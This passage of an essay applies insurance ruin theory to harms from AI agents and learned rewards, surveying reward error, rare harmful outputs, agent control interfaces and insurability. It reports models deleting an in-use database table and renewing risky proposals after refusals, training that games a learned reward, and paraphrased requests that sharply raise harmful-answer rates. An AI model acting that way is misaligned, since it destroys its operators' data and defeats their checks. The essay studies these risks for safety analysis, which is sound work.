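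A weaker version of the argument holds even when the average is finite. Suppose the two insurers in our running example could prevent the smallest 95% of their claims at no cost and still collect premiums at rate 1.2. With capital of 100, the exponential insurer's ruin probability would fall from 5 in 100 million to below $10^{-26}$, and the Pareto insurer's would fall from 1.5% to about 0.2%. Preventing small claims raises the Pareto insurer's average profit but does not reduce the large claims that cause most of its ruins.

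Commenters on the essay objected that an insurer's liabilities have an upper limit. Wentworth agreed that most real failures do bounded damage, with existential risks as the main exception, and put more weight on the number of different ways to fail. If a self-driving car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a problem, there are $100^6$, or a trillion, places for problems to occur. (Ignoring the order of the six leaves about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix one at a time.)

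This second version is about how often failures happen, not how large they are. Bounded harms are light-tailed, so if they are independent and the margin refills fast enough, a moderate margin can absorb them even if nobody fixes their causes.

One commenter replied that a product's failure rate only needs to be below some threshold, not zero. A product with a failure rate of 0.1% might reach 1% of its potential market, at 0.01% half of it, and at 0.001% nearly all of it. The threshold may be very low, but in some fields developers can reach it by testing and fixing. The commenter cited large technology companies as evidence, since their software is valuable despite its many bugs.

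This is a good reply when single failures do limited damage. For catastrophic failures, the threshold must apply to the rate of harms large enough to exhaust the margin, and testing may not be able to confirm that the threshold is met. To show with 95% confidence that such harms occur in fewer than one in a million actions, developers would need about 3 million representative actions with no such harm.

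The same commenter thought the long-tail argument applied to an AI system's ordinary mistakes, but much less to a system that competently works against people. Neither ruin argument covers deliberate harm well, because losses aren't random when a system chooses when to cause them.

### Whether the margin can refill

Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing plays the role of capital for the harms an agent causes, for three reasons. An insurer measures all its losses in money, but there is no agreed common unit for comparing a leaked customer record with a broken regulation. A unit of capital offsets any unit of loss, whereas human review and rollback each reduce different harms, by uncertain amounts. Finally, capital can cover a financial loss, but nothing can recall leaked data.

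We could deal with the first problem by keeping a separate margin for each kind of harm and adding up the probabilities of exhausting them. The third problem is more serious, because if a margin never refills and harms continue, failure is certain. With a margin of 50 and an average harm of 1, failure comes after about 50 harmful actions on average, whether the harms follow an exponential or a Pareto distribution.

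The tail still matters if the agent stops early. Over 25 harmful actions, the probability that total harm exceeds 50 is about 0.003% for exponential harms and roughly 2% for Pareto harms. So the two arguments still differ without replenishment, but only for a limited number of actions.

The best defense of the insurance model is that some margins do refill. A company can earn back money and restore deleted files from a backup. For harm that can't be undone, Nagaraj and Lee recommend prevention, meaning that the action is made impossible. They prove that detection and reversal can't bring the risk of irreversible harm within an acceptable limit, however large the budget. But they assume that review can't stop the irreversible action before it happens, and much of the conclusion follows from that assumption.

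### Charging each action against a reserve

Hao-Hsuan Chen's Actuarial Action Interface reviews an agent's actions before they happen and draws on a reserve that needs no replenishment. Each risky type of action has a fixed safe alternative, such as logging a request to delete a database table instead of deleting it. When the agent proposes an action, the interface estimates how much more harm the action could do than the alternative, then adds a safety margin to get a charge. If the remaining reserve covers the charge, the interface deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the safe alternative or refers the decision to a person. It doesn't return the charge to the reserve if the action turns out to be harmless.

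Let $\bar c_s$ be the charge for action $s$ and $L_s$ the extra harm it actually does. The guarantee requires that

$$P(L_s > \bar c_s \mid \text{history}) \le \alpha_s \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_s \alpha_s \le \alpha .$$

The probability that at least one action does more harm than its charge is then at most $\alpha$, because it can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities. So with probability at least $1-\alpha$, total extra harm never exceeds total charges, which can't exceed the initial reserve. This holds even if the harms are dependent, and for any tail.

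The tail affects the charges instead. For a 95% guarantee over 100 actions, each charge can have at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too low. The charge per action is then 7.6 if harms have the same distribution as the exponential insurer's claims, and about 30 if they have the same distribution as the Pareto insurer's. Over 1,000 actions, the charges rise to 9.9 and 77. The guarantee doesn't limit how far a harm can exceed its charge. In the 100-action case, when a charge is too low, the harm would exceed it by an average of 1 for exponential harms and 21 for Pareto harms.

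The interface has to estimate these charges from data. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) proposes conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit that new cases rarely exceed. In its standard form, a limit that is exceeded at most once in 2,000 cases requires at least 1,999 comparable past cases. The paper notes that the standard method generally fails if the agent adapts its behavior to the charges.

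That paper provides the mathematical basis for the scheme. One theorem shows that an agent can't reduce its total charge by splitting an action into smaller ones, if charges depend only on cumulative exposure and the interface tracks all of it. The paper doesn't name a tail class, but its reference measure of risk is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma L}\big], \qquad \gamma > 0,$$

where $L$ is the total loss. This contains the moment generating function, so it is infinite for Pareto harms. An interface that used it would refuse any action with such harms, however large the reserve, unless something capped them.

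*Insuring Every Action* tests the scheme on database changes, simulated refunds, and recorded sessions of agents handling retail and airline requests. The reserve needed to allow half of the agents' authority, weighted by its importance, ranged from 289 units for refunds to 6,457 for databases, though another passage puts the database figure above 8,000. Hao-Hsuan Chen attributes the range to how irreversible the worst action is in each setting.

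In the database test, raising the reserve from 6,250 to 6,500 units increased the share of sessions with a destructive action from zero to 53%, and average losses from 227 to 947. A reserve just large enough for the worst action removes most of the protection, so in practice the remaining reserve caps single actions.

In a small live test, three language models each attempted two database tasks, with five runs per task at each reserve level. With a reserve of 500, none of the 30 runs caused a loss. With a reserve of 6,500, two of the models deleted an in-use table in all five runs of one task, and the third did so in two of its five. After a first refusal at the lower reserve, the models made 1.0 to 2.4 further risky proposals on average, depending on the model and task.

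The losses in these tests follow rules and estimates chosen for the experiments, so the tests show how the interface works but not how heavy the tail of real harms is. Hao-Hsuan Chen doesn't claim that charging for actions makes an agent safer overall, since the agent could respond by behaving worse elsewhere.

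## Evidence on how failures of learning systems are distributed

The two arguments about learning agents differ only in their premise about how much harm one action can do. Most of the relevant studies measure something else, such as errors in a reward, noise in training, money lost in a simulated market, or the probability of a harmful answer. A heavy tail in one of these doesn't imply a heavy tail in harm.

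### Errors in a learned reward

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The predicted rating is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error.

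Training can raise $U$ by finding answers with large errors instead of good answers. To limit this, developers usually maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta\,D(P\|Q), \qquad D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of the original model's answers and $P$ that of the trained model's. The penalty $D$ is the relative entropy from the discussion of capital buffers, which machine-learning researchers call KL divergence.

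Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. Choose a high reward level $t$, and raise the probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$ while scaling down everything else slightly. The mean reward rises by at least about $c$, and the penalty is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)},$$

where $\bar F$ is the tail of the original rewards. If that tail is heavier than every exponential, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the penalty tends to zero.

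For example, suppose the original model's rewards have the same distribution as the Pareto insurer's claims:

| Reward level $t$ | New share of answers above $t$ | Gain in mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.7 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 16.7 | 0.0018 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 16.7 | 0.000024 |

The same gain becomes possible with almost no KL divergence. If the rewards instead had the exponential insurer's claim distribution, a gain of 16.7 would require a KL divergence of at least 13.8. Exponential tilting, which Kwa and colleagues also use in their proof for light tails, would achieve the gain with the smallest divergence.

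This failure is called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The measured reward becomes enormous while the true value is no better than the original model's, so training achieves nothing. Although the word "catastrophic" might suggest it, the model doesn't necessarily do great harm.

The same failure can also occur without the penalty, when we keep only answers whose reward exceeds $t$. If the error is subexponential and independent of $V$, and $V$ has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average $V of the answers we keep tends to the average over all answers as $t$ grows. This is because, by the principle of a single big jump, a very high reward almost always comes from a large error, and the error is independent of $V$.

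For light-tailed errors independent of $V$, Kwa and colleagues prove that the average value grows without limit as the penalty weight $\beta$ falls to zero, if $V$ has no upper limit. This result seems to need finite exponential moments of every order, which is a stronger condition than light tails in the broad sense used in ruin theory. For example, if the error is exponential with mean 1 and $V$ is standard normal, an optimal policy exists only for $\beta > 1$, and its average value is $1/\beta$, which never exceeds 1.

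### Testing reward models

To find out which case applied, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

The rewards looked approximately normal in two of the three tests. In the third, Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous, but Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to its scores on texts generated by Llama, because a language model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

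Random samples reveal little about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13.4 and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02, whereas the gains in the table require almost no KL divergence. But the researchers couldn't search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so they couldn't rule out much larger rewards.

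Light tails also don't explain why training on a learned reward can go wrong in practice. Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true performance eventually declines under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true value are dependent, because the features that produce large errors may also make answers worse.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which independence fails. Let the value $V$ be standard normal, and let the error be normal with variance 4 if $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Both are light-tailed, and the error averages zero at every value of $V$. As the required reward rises, the average of $V$ approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because the highest rewards come mostly from values near the top of the interval. They are right that the average stays bounded.

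A bounded reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure but, unlike the insurer's cap on claims, it wouldn't limit the harm. Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Later work on reward error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested reward models that are now old, so its empirical result is mainly of historical interest. The theory has developed further. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also found that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines the outcome. They distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this distinction to general-purpose AI.

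Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal has the larger variance, the goal still rises with the measure when the goal and discrepancy are correlated.

Their other example combines an exponentially distributed goal with a Pareto discrepancy that tends to be large when the goal is small. As the required measured score rises, the average goal falls towards zero, its worst possible value. It falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter power-law tail, so a lighter tail isn't always safer, even among heavy-tailed errors. If the smallest possible discrepancy is 1, requiring a measured score above 100 leaves an average goal of about 0.001 when the tail index is 1.5, but only 0.00001 when it is 2.5 (the lighter tail).

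Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence. The version of order 2 is

$$D_2(P\|Q) = \ln \sum_x \frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)} .$$

Because $D_2$ squares $P$, it increases sharply when $P$ gives much more probability to very rare answers. In the three rows of the table above, $D_2$ rises from 7.1 to 9.3 and then 11.7, even though the KL divergence falls towards zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in mean reward is at most $\sigma\sqrt{e^{D_2}-1}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original rewards. A limit on $D_2$ therefore limits the gain whenever the variance of those rewards is finite.

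The theorems of Zhang and colleagues cover rewards whose tails are no heavier than the tail $e^{-x^\theta}$ of Weibull claims, including when $\theta<1$. They also cover a simple alternative to training, in which the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The best reward then grows at most like $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. If $\theta = 1/2$, going from 10 answers to 1,000 multiplies this bound by nine, compared with three for an exponential tail.

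In these experiments, Rényi penalties reduced extreme rewards and kept the learned reward closer to a reference reward than KL penalties did. The rewards were deliberately made heavy-tailed or attacked with chosen tokens, so the results support the remedy but don't show how common heavy-tailed reward errors are.

### Noise in training updates

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that reduce its error on random batches of data. Because each batch differs, the steps are noisy. Much as losses can carry an insurer's surplus below zero, this noise can carry the parameters out of a local minimum, a setting where every small change increases the error.

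Suppose a minimum has walls of height $H$, its edge is at distance $w$, and the noise has scale $\varepsilon$. With Gaussian noise, the parameters have to climb the wall gradually, and the average time to escape is roughly $e^{2H/\varepsilon^2}$. With noise of tail index $\alpha < 2$, one jump can clear the wall, so its height hardly matters, and the average time is proportional to $(w/\varepsilon)^\alpha$. If $\alpha = 1.5$, doubling the width makes escape take 2.8 times as long.

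Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban argued in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that real gradient noise is heavy-tailed. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama replied in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2021) that this depends on how the noise is measured. They found heavy tails when they pooled the noise across a network's parameters, but roughly Gaussian noise when they compared different batches.

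Pooling noise across parameters can produce a heavy-looking tail even if each parameter's noise is Gaussian, because some parameters have much noisier gradients than others. Mixing exponential claims with different means has the same effect. Variation between batches matters more for escape from a minimum, because it determines how the parameters move from one step to the next. The dispute doesn't seem to be over, as Zhang and colleagues still list gradient noise among the heavy-tailed quantities in machine learning.

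The "loss" in this theory is a random movement of the parameters. Escaping a minimum may be useful, and Şimşekli and colleagues argue that jumps help training find wider minima. If a jump spoils a training run, developers can usually return to a saved copy. The mathematics closely parallels that of the two kinds of ruin, but we can infer little from it about how much harm a finished model could do.

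### Learning to avoid extreme losses

In reinforcement learning for finance, the loss is an amount of money, so its tail directly affects the risk of ruin. The losses that are most important to avoid are rare, so a program has few examples to learn from. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) fits a generalized Pareto tail to moderately large losses and extrapolates to larger ones. It then adjusts the policy to reduce conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases.

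The first test of the extrapolation method used simulated Pareto losses. The policy had one parameter, which changed the scale of the losses but not their tail index, and the goal was to minimize the average of the worst 0.2% of losses. Each of the 500 training steps used 2,000 simulated losses, so a simple average of the worst cases relied on only four. Over 50 runs, the extrapolation method approached the best parameter faster than simple averaging did, and its advantage grew as the tail became heavier.

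Even under the best policy in this test, the worst 0.2% of losses averaged 95 with a tail index of 2.5 and about 1,800 with an index of 1.25. The policy couldn't change the tail index, so it couldn't remove the risk of a single enormous loss. The test also favored the method, because the simulated tail had exactly the form the method assumes.

In the second test, a bank has sold an option on a share priced at 1,000 and trades weekly for half a year to limit its losses. The policy sets how much of one type of risk to offset with other options. From a million simulations, Davar and colleagues estimated that offsetting about 60% was best, which left an average loss of about 40 in the worst 0.1% of cases. Their method again came closer to the best policy than simple averaging did, though neither converged to it exactly. Its advantage was larger with 1,000 simulated price paths per step than with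 10,000.

This first version had to re-estimate the risk separately for every parameter, so it was too slow for neural networks. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) removed this limitation in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* by computing the effect of all parameters at once.

In the main test, a network hedges an option that pays out if a share priced at 100 ends above 140 after 63 trading days. The share price has about a 2.5% chance of jumping during that period. A typical jump multiplies the price by about 1.5, so one jump is usually enough to cause a large loss.

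Pérez Mendoza and Godin compared their policy with an otherwise identical one trained on a simple average of the worst losses:

| Hedging loss | Simple averaging | Extreme-value method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary sample, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme price paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme price paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme price paths, maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

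The extreme sample contains 3,000 price paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payouts. On these paths, the new method cut the mean loss by 43%. The advantage persisted when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training paths between 50,000 and 400,000.

However, in a separate comparison over four training runs, the two methods ended with similar average losses in the worst 0.1% of all cases, the quantity both were designed to minimize. The new method differed mainly in reaching that level faster and more consistently. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the results on extreme paths as an equal reduction in overall risk.

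These experiments show that a program can learn something useful about extreme losses from moderate ones. But the heavy tails come from the simulated costs and markets, so the experiments aren't evidence about whether learning systems' own mistakes have heavy tails.

### Rare harmful outputs

Language models answer so many queries that even very rare failures occur regularly. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to each query, a million queries a day produce one such answer a day on average. Testing a few thousand queries would probably find none.

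Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to forecast rare harmful behavior. Each query has a probability $p$ of producing the behavior. In their data, the highest $p$ among $n$ queries increased with $n$, and the corresponding $-\ln p$ fell roughly as a power of $n$. They fitted this relationship to the ten queries with the highest $p$ in a test set and extrapolated to larger sets.

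Suppose the worst of 100 queries has $p = e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, and the worst of 1,000 has $p = e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries $n$ halves $-\ln p$, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have $p = 8\%$ and the worst of 100,000 should have $p = 29\%$.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the probability in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a lognormal distribution to $-\ln p$ for all queries. Underestimates matter more here because they make a model look safer than it is.

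Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little computation but misses other ways of saying the same thing. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst query's probability of producing such an answer would exceed one half. All the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption would fail if users changed their approach after seeing the model's answers.

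Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single answer can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small and medium-sized models trained to refuse them, first taking each model's most likely answer and then sampling 10,000 answers per request:

| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
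|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, as researchers do for ruin probabilities. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. As with ruin, finding the ideal sampling distribution would require already knowing the probability being estimated, so they search for a good approximation. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

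Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One paraphrase raised it from 0.02% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low for another.

They also used 30% of 7,725 paraphrases to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But the paraphrases came from only 309 requests, with 25 versions of each. The random split appears to have been by paraphrase. If so, almost every request had versions in both sets, which made the test easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

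The "tail risk" in both studies is a probability that measures how often harmful answers occur, not how much harm each one does. It corresponds to an insurer's claim rate, but ruin also depends on the size of the claims. If claims came half as often and premiums stayed the same, the exponential insurer's ruin probability at a capital of 50 would fall by a factor of about two billion, while the Pareto insurer's would fall only about sevenfold at very large capital. We would therefore need to know the distribution of harm to tell how much a given reduction in harmful answers lowers the probability of ruin.

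### Errors over long tasks

On a long task, an agent can fail through one fatal error or through many small errors that add up. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, the agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. If the agent can notice and repair errors, its progress is more like a surplus that refills between claims, and it fails only when errors come faster than it can repair them.

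The overall failure rate doesn't distinguish these two cases, but the timing of failures might. Failures start immediately if the chance of a fatal error is constant, but are rare early on if small errors have to accumulate, just as early ruin is rare for the insurer with exponential claims. Records of when agents fail and how large their errors were would therefore be more informative than success rates alone.

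Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. They propose extending their method to longer conversations by multiplying the weights from each turn, but this could make the estimates much less precise. If the mean square of each turn's weight were 2 and the turns were independent, the mean square of the product over ten turns would be $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. Ruin simulations with exponential tilting avoid this problem because their weights vary only with the deficit at ruin.

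Success rates measure how often agents complete their tasks, but the ruin arguments are about catastrophic harm. An agent that gives up after 50 steps has failed but may have done no harm, while one that completes its task may have deleted something important along the way.

### Accident reports

Reports of accidents come closer to measuring harm, but they are a biased sample. A single dramatic failure, such as the deletion of a company's database, is easy to recognize and newsworthy, while a thousand small mistakes that do the same total harm may never be reported.

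Suppose harms are exponential with mean 1, and the chance that someone reports a harm is proportional to its size. The average reported harm is 2, and about 4% of reported harms exceed 5, compared with 0.7% of all harms. This bias alone wouldn't turn an exponential tail into a power law, but in a small collection of reports the two would be hard to tell apart.

To classify an accident correctly, we need to know how the damage built up as well as its total. A list of accidents would probably record Knight Capital's failure as one huge loss, but for the ruin arguments it was an accumulation of small ones.

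### What insurers say

Insurers have a financial reason to study how AI losses are distributed. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It lists six conditions that make a risk insurable, including independent losses and a limit on the largest possible loss. It concludes that the only new obstacle to insuring AI risk is that many policyholders rely on a few models.

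It also cites remarks by Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, reported by the *Financial Times*. He argued that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but would struggle to price a mistake by an AI provider that caused "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" for many companies.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing 1 unit because of AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay 10 a year, and the chance of paying more than 30 is below one in 10 million. Now suppose half of each company's risk comes from a shared model, which has a 0.5% chance per year of failing for everyone. The expected payment is still 10, but the insurer pays 1,000 once every 200 years on average.

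As with the hailstorm, data on individual losses would show no heavy tail, because no company in this example loses more than 1 unit. To treat each shared failure as one large claim, an insurer would need to know how many of its customers rely on the same model.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* uses public product descriptions, regulatory filings and press reports to record what insurers say they cover, not what they have paid. It supports the concern that AI losses are not independent, but it can't show how large those losses are or whether their distribution has a heavy tail.
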